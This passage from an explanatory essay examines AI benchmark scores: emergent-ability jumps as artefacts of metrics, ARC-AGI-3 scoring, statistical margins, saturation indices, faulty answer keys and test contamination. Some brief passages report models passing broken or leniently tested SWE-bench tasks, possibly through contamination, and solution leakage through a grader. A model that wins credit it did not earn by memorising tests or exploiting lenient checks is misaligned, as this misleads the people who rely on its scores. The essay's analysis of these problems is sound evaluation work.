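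A test with few problems makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets half its steps right produces a perfect ten-step answer about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 164 such problems, the same number as in HumanEval, it would score zero about 85% of the time, and an observer might conclude that it had no ability.

The three-digit sums fit this account fairly well. If a correct answer means getting three digits right, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. The second model was about twice the size of the first, and the third was about thirteen times the size of the second. For each doubling in size, the share of correct sums rose by about 6 points between the first two models and 19 points between the second and third. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points and then 13, so by this measure improvement did not suddenly accelerate.

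Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact scoring gave the familiar jump on longer answers. The improvement became smooth when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the pieces of an answer that must be changed, added or deleted to correct it. After generating more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models got more answers exactly right than chance would predict.

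Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because there is no chain of steps. Only the option the model gives the highest probability counts. If the right option slowly gains probability, the score for that question stays at 0 until that option passes all the others, and then becomes 1. When this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the overall score jumps.

More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under exact matching or multiple-choice scoring. These may simply be the most common ways of scoring such tasks, which weakens the figure as evidence that the scoring method causes the jumps. The experiments on image recognition are more convincing. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to classify handwritten characters, and accuracy rose smoothly with network size. When they gave credit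 only for classifying three characters in a row correctly, the score jumped instead.

Schaeffer said in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes a weaker claim, that some claimed jumps appear to be mirages, and states that nothing in it shows that language models cannot have emergent abilities. It also notes that mistakes in different steps are not really independent.

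That admission matters more for some tests than for others. A model adding two numbers may get one digit wrong and the rest right. In an ARC puzzle, a model that misunderstands the rule will probably get many cells wrong at once, while one that understands it may get them all right. Multiplying separate probabilities for each cell would therefore make success look much less likely than it is.

### Steady ability and uneven scores

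Percentages can also mislead when each question has only one step. Exam designers deal with this by using an item response model, a statistical model that predicts success on a question from the solver's ability and the question's difficulty. The simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is ability and b is difficulty. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

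Now suppose that a test contains only questions of equal difficulty, and that the ability of the best model rises by exactly one unit a year:

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

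The model improved at the same rate throughout, but someone who watched its scores from year 1 to year 4 would report that progress was speeding up. From year 5 onwards, progress would seem to be running out.

How suddenly the score rises also depends on the mix of questions. If half the questions were three units easier and the other half three units harder, the scores over the same seven years would be 25, 37, 45, 50, 55, 63 and 75%. The rapid rise in the middle would become a plateau. A benchmark is therefore especially likely to show a sudden jump when its questions are all about equally hard.

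The model can't be used to prove that ability rose steadily, because "steady" here only means that the odds grew by the same factor each year. One unit may take far more research than another, or make far more difference to users. But the model can help researchers look for a real jump. If a system's ability suddenly rises by two units, its scores should rise on easy and hard questions at the same time, by amounts that the formula predicts, and probably on related tests too. Epoch AI uses a similar formula to combine many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. A rise confined to one test is more likely to reflect something about that test, or training aimed at it.

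### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3 has both a chain of steps and a steep scoring rule. With the cap written in, a completed level earns

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* takes the baseline from a good but not exceptional player, such as the third-best of the four or five people who finished the level. (The formula allows a level score of up to 132%, although the paper's text gives the limit as 115%.) Restarting a level counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains. Thinking between actions costs nothing, however long it takes.

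The score for a game with n levels is a weighted average:

E = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of its levels completed, so that very efficient play on a few levels cannot make up for unfinished ones. The final score is the average over all games.

The foundation squares the ratio because a plain ratio would give half credit to a model that needed twice as many actions as a person. It considered this too generous for a test meant to separate near-human play from much clumsier play.

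Levels come in a fixed order, so a model that fails the second never reaches the third. Imagine a game with five levels and a model that has the same chance of completing each level it reaches. Its average score would be:

| Chance of completing each level | Score with as many actions as people | Score with twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 12% | 3% |
| 80% | 46% | 11% |
| 95% | 83% | 21% |

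A model that improved from the top right of this table to the bottom left would rise from 0.5% to 83%, but most of its early progress would barely show. The chain is harder to complete in longer games. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game.

The near-zero scores at launch, though, came mainly from the models' failure to complete levels, not from the squaring. The foundation stops a model when it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. A model that finished every level would therefore score at least 4% overall, but the best one scored about 0.5%. It could have scored at most 2.5% with a plain ratio, and at most 12.5% with full credit for every level it completed.

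By the same reasoning, squaring the ratio did not cause the later rise. With a plain ratio, GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness would have been at least 54%, which is still a gain of more than 50 points since launch.

It is harder to judge how sudden that gain was. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.43%, 7.8% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. The second improvement was about seven times as large as the first in percentage points, but both were almost exactly 3.0 in the units of the item response model. The conversion is rough because the ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency as well as success, and three results could line up by chance. Still, the converted scores don't support the idea that Astra improved on its predecessor by an unusually large amount.

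The recordings of play suggest that models may improve more abruptly within a single game. They tended to play badly while they misunderstood a game and efficiently once they had worked it out. If models come to understand each game all at once, but different games at different times, their average score will rise gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar hypothesis from Michaud and colleagues, who suggest that networks learn many separate small skills and can do a task once they have all the skills the task requires. The smooth average could then hide real jumps, the reverse of the usual complaint about benchmarks.

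### Thresholds that a finer measure does not remove

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the best experimental reply to the metric objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by training loss instead of size. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how bad its predictions are.

The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, and tested copies saved during training on 12 sets of tasks. Copies with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a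 collection of math word problems.

To see whether scoring had caused the flat stretch, Du and colleagues measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option on the two exams. This also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. If the models' knowledge had been growing before then, that probability should have started to rise earlier.

They also criticise the Brier score, one of the measures that had made emergence disappear. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On a four-option exam, a model that always answers A with complete certainty scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model does better than chance, but the second score looks like a big improvement on the first.

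Du and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the earlier result for LaMDA, in which a jump disappeared under the Brier score. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than random guessing on the four tasks shown, though this calculation depends on a guess about how Schaeffer's team had scaled the scores.

This is good evidence that some abilities have a starting point, though it covers less than the paper's conclusion suggests. The team checked finer measures only on the two exams. The word problems need several correct steps and earn credit only for the final answer, so their scores could still have stayed flat because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. The value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into pieces, so another developer cannot use it as a general warning threshold.

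Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the curves showed a bend rather than a leap. On MMLU the bend came at 25%, the score for random guessing, so a model would reach a score threshold of 90% long after the ability had begun to develop.

Another reply is theoretical. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task that a network can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages through which it processes its input. Giving partial credit won't reveal the ability in a network with one layer too few. At least some jumps are therefore real, which the original paper never denied. The result doesn't show how many of the jumps on ordinary benchmarks have such a cause.

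Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for sudden changes as one very small model, with 3.6 million parameters, learned to write Shakespeare-like text letter by letter. At a point early in training, several statistics of its output shifted together as random fragments gave way to real words, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

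These statistics describe the words a network produces, though people sometimes cite them as evidence of abrupt changes inside it. A word is correct only if all its letters are right, so a count of correct words can jump for the same reason as a count of correct sums. The evidence would be stronger if measurements of the network's internal workings had changed at the same moment.

Krakauer and colleagues would ask for evidence of that kind because, they argue, emergence in complex systems means that a system has organised itself so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. Engineers can predict how water flows without following each molecule, whether or not the flow appeared suddenly. A language model could therefore acquire a new internal method of addition while its scores rose smoothly. Its scores could also jump from 8% to 80% because it made fewer mistakes with the same method.

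The philosopher Vladimír Havlík is more favourable to emergence in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). He argues that abilities such as recognising a cat belong to the network as a whole and cannot be inferred from its individual neurons. He may be right about what abilities consist of, but that gives no reason to expect them to appear suddenly or at a particular score.

### Why a jump in usefulness can still be real

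*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under all-or-nothing scoring but rises smoothly under a finer measure. The finer measure is usually better for researchers who want to predict how the next model will perform. But a user may care only about complete success. For example, getting most of the digits in an account number right doesn't help if the payment goes to the wrong account.

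Suppose an office task has ten steps, and a success saves an employee one hour while a failure takes two hours to repair. Delegating the task to a model saves time on average only if the model succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole task 60% of the time, and the employee loses about 12 minutes per task on average. At 97% per step, the model completes the task 74% of the time, and the employee gains about 13 minutes. An improvement of two percentage points per step is therefore enough to make the model useful for this task.

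In a case like this, the jump in usefulness is real even though the underlying skill rose smoothly. The same could be true of a harmful task that requires a long series of correct steps. All-or-nothing scoring is then the right way to measure the outcome, provided the test has about as many steps as the real task and treats mistakes the same way.

The last condition is easy to overlook, but many real mistakes can be corrected. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step task without error 35% of the time. If it also has a reliable check after each step and one more attempt when the check fails, each step succeeds 99% of the time, assuming the second attempt is as good as the first. It then completes 90% of the tasks.

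## What can a score near the ceiling still show?

By late 2026 the best models scored above 90% on all three versions of ARC-AGI, as they had for two years or more on MMLU and HumanEval. In this range a model's ability can keep growing while its score hardly moves. Such a score is still informative if the test can detect small differences and its answer key is accurate enough to make 100% achievable.

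### The margin around a score

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its designers might have written. A model that scores 90% on one set might score 88% or 93% on another set of the same kind. If s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions, the usual estimate of this sampling error is the standard error:

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true success rate about 19 times out of 20. For a score of 90% on HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164), or 2.3 percentage points, so the margin is 4.6 points in either direction. GPT-4o's 90.2% on HumanEval is therefore compatible with a true success rate between about 86% and 95%. HumanEval's margin is about nine times MMLU's, which is half a point.

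Comparing two models is harder, because both scores are uncertain. If two models score about 90% on HumanEval and their mistakes are independent, the margin of error on the difference is 6.5 points. In practice they answer the same questions, which narrows the margin. Suppose model A solves eight problems that model B fails, B solves two that A fails, and they agree on the rest. A leads by 3.7 points, and the margin on that lead is also about 3.7 points. This calculation requires each model's result on each problem, but most announcements give only the totals.

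The margin in points shrinks as scores rise, to 2.6 points at 97% on HumanEval, but each point then represents a larger difference in ability. If we assume the problems are equally difficult, HumanEval's margin in the item response model's units grows from 0.3 at a score of 50% to 0.9 at 97%.

Even a model that answers all n questions on a benchmark correctly could have a true failure rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For HumanEval, that is 1.8%. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts would require it to solve about 3,000 problems without a mistake.

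Sampling error matters less for thresholds than for rankings. A model that scores 97% on HumanEval almost certainly has a true success rate above 90%, even if we can't tell whether it is better than a model that scores 95%.

### When the best models tie

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of calculation into an index of saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. The index uses the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅.

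They begin by shrinking the test on paper. In place of the number of questions they use its square root, n_eff = √n, so HumanEval counts as about 13 questions and MMLU as about 119. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the true sizes the largest tests would get a low index even if the leading scores were very close. The next step is the standard error of the gap between the two scores:

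SE_gap = √(s₁(1 − s₁) / n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅) / n_eff)

Dividing the gap by this error shows how large it is compared with the noise, and a final formula turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

S = e^(−R²)

If the five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7, very high from 0.9, and low or very low below 0.3.

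Suppose that a test has 164 questions and the top five scores run from 97% down to 94%:

| Step | With the reduced size | With the full size |
|---|---|---|
| Questions counted | 12.8 | 164 |
| Standard error of the gap | 8.2 points | 2.3 points |
| R, for a gap of 3 points | 0.37 | 1.31 |
| Saturation index S | 0.87 | 0.18 |

The same five scores give high saturation in one column and low saturation in the other. But a low saturation index doesn't mean the benchmark can rank the models. With the full size, R is still below 1.96, so an ordinary significance test would not separate the best model from the fifth-best. A gap that barely passed the significance test would have an index of about 0.02.

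Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' evaluation reports and widely cited papers. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of them, and very high on 14 of those. It was high or very high on 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. When the team considered many properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Whether a test used multiple choice or open answers made no clear difference.

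The role of age makes sense because developers have had longer to improve their models on older tests, but the data can't show that this is the cause. The role of size is partly built into the index, because its formula includes the number of questions. A longer test with the same five scores therefore gets a lower index. Longer tests do separate close competitors better, but that follows from sampling statistics, and the survey adds little evidence for it.

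Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were no less saturated than public ones. They reject the idea that public tests saturate faster, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true share among private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Tests are also kept private to keep their questions out of training data, and models can improve on questions they have never seen, so private tests can still saturate.

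Benchmarks built by experts seemed to last longer than others of the same age, and the paper gives ARC-AGI as an example. The first version of ARC-AGI is no longer a good example, because even some smaller models now score above 95% on it.

The count of 29 depends heavily on the settings. When the team used the true number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin, out of five. When it used the top three models instead of the top five, 48% did. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them is saturated.

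A test that every model fails can also have a high index. The formula uses the best score so far as its ceiling, so the index is close to 1 when five models do equally badly. Shortly after ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading models all scored below 1%, so its index would have been very high. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model can end it; on ARC-AGI-3, it ended within six months.

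### Wrong keys and lenient marking

All these calculations assume that a perfect solver would score 100%. If the answer key is wrong, or the marking requires something missing from the question, correct answers earn no credit and the real ceiling is lower. Marking that is too lenient raises scores by giving credit for wrong answers.

MMLU has many wrong or unclear questions. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. More than 9% of these 5,700 questions were faulty. The estimate for the whole test is lower, at 6.49%, because the subjects differ in size. That is about 900 of the 14,079 questions, compared with Gemini Ultra's lead of about 28 questions over human experts in 2023.

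Some of the faults look like careless copying. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and option D disappeared. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that doesn't appear anywhere. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the sample. In about a third of the virology questions, the answer key was wrong.

A perfect solver would be marked wrong on most questions with an incorrect answer key, but could guess what the examiner wanted on some of the unclear ones. MMLU's real ceiling is therefore probably between 94% and 100%. A model that scores 90% and gets credit for up to half of the faulty questions answers between 93% and 96% of the sound ones correctly.

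Leaving out the faulty virology questions raised the scores of ten leading models from 55–60% to 86–93%. It also changed their order, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rising from 16th place to joint first. Gema and colleagues see such changes as a critical problem for comparing models. But only 43 questions remained in the virology sample, and joint first place and fifth place differ by just one correct answer.

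At least one reported change must have a cause other than the removal of faulty questions. GPT-4's score on human sexuality drops from 91% to 43%, and that removal could explain the drop only if more than four-fifths of the questions were faulty. The scores on the full set of questions came from another group's evaluation, so a difference in test conditions is a more likely cause.

In law and formal logic, models did about as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the answer key. The law result could also have arisen without memorisation, because some of the law questions are faulty in that they fail to say that US law applies, and a model that answers under US law can still choose the expected answer.

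HumanEval's main problem was lenient marking. The re-marking mentioned earlier, from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used about 80 times as many unit tests on the same 164 problems. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means the original tests had accepted about 20 wrong programs. An observer who had set a threshold at 85% would have counted a crossing that disappeared under stricter marking.

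The team also rewrote all the official solutions and found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten of these were logic errors. One official program, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejects the 31st of every month because it is missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests caught the mistake.

### What an audit of failures finds

As models improve, faulty questions account for more and more of their remaining failures. Suppose that one question in ten is faulty and that nobody can earn credit for it:

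| Success on sound questions | Score on the whole test | Share of failures on faulty questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 99% | 89% | 92% |

Between the last two rows, the model's failure rate on sound questions falls by a factor of ten, but its score rises by only 8 points. An auditor who checked only the questions the model failed would find that 53% of them were faulty in the first of these rows and 92% in the second, although only 10% of all the questions on the test are faulty.

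Researchers compared 103 image-recognition models on *ImageNet-Hard*, a collection of difficult pictures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that between 42% and 48% of the five most accurate models' mistakes were on pictures that reviewers or automated judges had marked as mislabelled.

The same effect matters for OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software tasks, had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

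They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose these tasks for their high failure rate.

In most of the faulty tasks, the tests required programs to match details of the original programmer's solution. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working program that used another name failed. Other tests checked for work that the description had left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

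If all 82 tasks were impossible, the ceiling would be about 84%, just above the best score at the time. But a model can sometimes guess or remember a hidden requirement. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and it suspects contamination. A score above 84% may therefore be no better evidence of programming skill than a score just below it.

The 362 tasks outside the audit probably contain few tests that are too strict, since o3 usually passed them. They could still contain tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find. Finding those requires reviewing solutions that passed, as some of the projects' maintainers have done.

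All of this happened despite careful checking in advance. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped select the tasks, with three reviewing each one. Epoch had estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks for closer review.

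AI agents then investigated each of the 286 tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, classed 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, and by their judgements 249 were broken. These are 27% and 34% of the whole benchmark. Both shares count the other 445 tasks as sound, although nobody reviewed them as closely, so the true share could be higher.

Models can pass some broken tasks. If a model failed all 200 tasks on the shorter list, it could score at most 73%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 of them. Some of those passes were probably undeserved, because the tests for some tasks accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share that the AI-assisted review found.

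OpenAI's models compete on both benchmarks, so the company has some interest in blaming the tests when its models fail. But the audits also cast doubt on the models' successes, so self-interest is a less convincing explanation for the findings.

### A corrected FrontierMath

Epoch AI reviewed all of FrontierMath instead of concentrating on problems that models had failed. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. The final share was higher, as *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

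If every one of these errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 58% on the old version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that after the correction, scores rose for all models but their ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest. The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but they could have seriously misled anyone waiting for a model to reach a particular score.

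According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the wording of one published sample problem contained a mistake. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, but their answer didn't match the key. Such errors can go unnoticed, so the key is worth checking when different models keep giving the same "wrong" answer.

Even a corrected test can be too small for precise measurement. The hardest tier of the old version had 48 private problems, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% with a standard error of 6 points, or a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The new version has 41. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to missing one of them, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 87% to almost 100%.

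The figures from these audits are easier to compare as shares of each whole benchmark:

| Benchmark | Items reviewed closely | How the auditors chose them | Faulty share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 | At random, 100 per subject | About 6.5% |
| HumanEval | All 164 | No selection | 11% had defective official solutions |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | Tasks o3 did not solve consistently | At least 16% |
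| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | Tasks an automated filter had flagged | 27% or 34%, depending on the reviewers |
| FrontierMath | All 350, with AI assistance | No selection | 42% |

### Saturation as mastery

A saturated benchmark may still be a valid test. Any two pocket calculators would tie on a test of long division, and we would rightly conclude that both can divide. Akhtar and colleagues similarly argue that when the best AI models reach the ceiling of a valid test, they may have mastered the task. The test can no longer rank those models, but it can still identify weaker ones that have not reached the ceiling.

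A score near the ceiling can still show that a model meets a minimum standard. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collected the scores that developers had published by August 2026. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU, slightly above Gemini Ultra's score in 2023. None of the four leading models in the survey had a published MMLU score.

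Sarvam-105B clearly trailed the leaders on harder tests. It scored 11.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, while Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. Agarwal and Jain conclude that high scores on saturated tests show that a model is competent, but not that it is among the best. This seems right, although most of the scores come from developers, who choose which results to publish.

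Correcting a test's faults is a partial check on whether a high score reflects mastery. If the model has mastered the task, its score should rise towards 100% once the faults are gone. The leading models' virology scores rose to around 90%, which suggests that most of their apparent failures came from faulty questions. GPT-4's HumanEval score fell by 12 points when the marking improved, so its original 88.4% overstated how well it could write even short functions.

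## Can a model pass because it has seen the test?

Even a test with a perfect answer key can mislead if the model's training data contains test items or close variants of them. This problem, called contamination, can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, and many benchmarks are freely available online.

### Copies, equivalents and practice

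A model can be exposed to a test in three ways. The simplest is to have seen an exact copy of a test item. It may also have seen an equivalent item, which is harder to spot because the wording, names or programming language may differ while the same solution still works. Or it may have been trained on many problems of the same kind and format, none of which matches a test item, much as a student works through past exam papers.

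The effect of copies is easy to calculate if we assume the model always gets the copied items right. If k is the share of the test that it knows and u is its success rate on the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k) × u

A model that solves 70% of unseen items and has memorized the answers to half the test scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85%. It would reach an 85% threshold without being able to solve 85% of unseen items. A model that solves 80% of unseen items would need to have memorized only a quarter of the test, and one that solves 84% about a sixteenth. Slight contamination can therefore push a model over a threshold it was already close to.

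In practice, exposure is often less effective than this. Olmo 3 is a language model whose developers publish its training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made up of 1,000 logic puzzles, in the data for the model's last training stage. A model that knew half the answers would score at least 50%, but Olmo 3 scored 32.9%. Its score had risen by only 4.5 points during that stage, an increase the team attributes mainly to the copies. (Olmo's developers have since fixed the error.)

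The formula also assumes that the known items are a random selection. If they are mostly easy ones that the model would have solved anyway, knowing them adds little to the score.

### How researchers look for exposure

Developers can search their training data for text that overlaps with the test, usually by looking for shared runs of words. This finds copies but misses most paraphrases. An embedding search can find some of the paraphrases. It uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

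*IronLLM* (2026), a report on a compact language model, describes a check that combines the two methods. The developers searched the model's main training text for runs of five words shared with test questions, but used embeddings only on the smaller set of instructions for later training. A paraphrased test question in the main text could therefore have gone undetected. Outsiders can't run either search on most commercial models, because the companies keep their training data secret.

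A fresh test avoids this problem. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built one called GSM1k to match GSM8k, a popular 2021 set of school maths problems. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, and other people solved them independently to check the answers. The team kept 1,205 of 2,108 problems after these checks and a final selection that matched the size of the answers to GSM8k's. They did not release the test publicly.

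The new problems closely matched the old ones. When people had to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on it, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. By the formula above, we would expect that drop if Phi-2 had already known roughly one in eight GSM8k problems.

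The leading models may have done well because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

However, a small drop doesn't show that a strong model had little exposure. If a model can solve 95% of new problems, knowing the answers to half the old test raises its score by only 2.5 points. But for judging whether the model has crossed a threshold, score inflation matters more than exposure, and a matched test directly measures the inflation from copied items.

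Copying did not fully explain the drops. Models that gave GSM8k's text a higher probability, a sign that they might have seen it, tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as a squared correlation, which would mean a stronger link.) One model had a large drop even though it gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8k's solutions leaked through this grader. Developers may also have collected similar problems for training, or chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8k.

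Researchers can also compare a model's results on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date of its newest training data. A sudden drop in scores after the cutoff suggests contamination, but the newer items may be harder. Newer items can also contain old content, such as when a programming contest author reuses an old problem with a new story.

Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. If a model passes the original but fails the paraphrase, it may have memorised the original. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models also commonly fail the original and pass a paraphrase, which memorising the original can't explain. Suppose a model passes 12 questions only in their original wording and 10 others only as paraphrases. Most of the 12 probably reflect the model's general sensitivity to wording, so counting them all as memorised would be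 a mistake.

### What was in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for equivalent items on a larger scale than earlier studies. They searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a 1% sample of its earlier training text, about 260 gigabytes in total. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

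For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a list containing other lists. The training data included a function that did the same job by a different method, with almost no wording in common.

For each test item, the team used embeddings to find the closest 0.1% of training texts, then had a language model check about a hundred of them from each dataset for duplicates. A stronger model rechecked the pairs the first had flagged. The team found duplicates for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of the problems in a test from the programming contest site CodeForces. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

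The 100% figure for MBPP needs some caution. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly flagged about 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. If its mistakes were independent, examining a hundred unrelated texts per exercise would produce at least one false duplicate for 99% of exercises. But these errors can't explain the whole result, because about 40% of the close matches counted as duplicates, and so did the single closest match for 90% of the exercises. The judge also missed some real duplicates, particularly for CodeForces.

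The team then tested whether the filters that developers use would have removed the duplicates:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's, based on 13-word overlaps | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's, based on 50-character overlaps | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

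These percentages probably understate how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already filtered some of the easiest cases out of their data. Still, a developer's statement that it has removed test items from its data is little evidence that it has removed equivalent ones.

### Training on half a test

To test whether such duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on them deliberately. They split each benchmark in half and trained the model on exact copies or reworded versions of one half. For the reasoning tests, they included worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a control benchmark meant to measure a related skill.

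The largest gains came on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark built on long stories. The team used its 250 murder mysteries, each with two suspects. A program generates the facts of each case, and a language model then turns them into a story. For the reworded versions in this table, the team kept the same murderer but changed the clues about the innocent suspect and generated new stories.

| Benchmark and training items | Score before | Trained half, after | Other half, after | Control, before and after |
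|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, reworded | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
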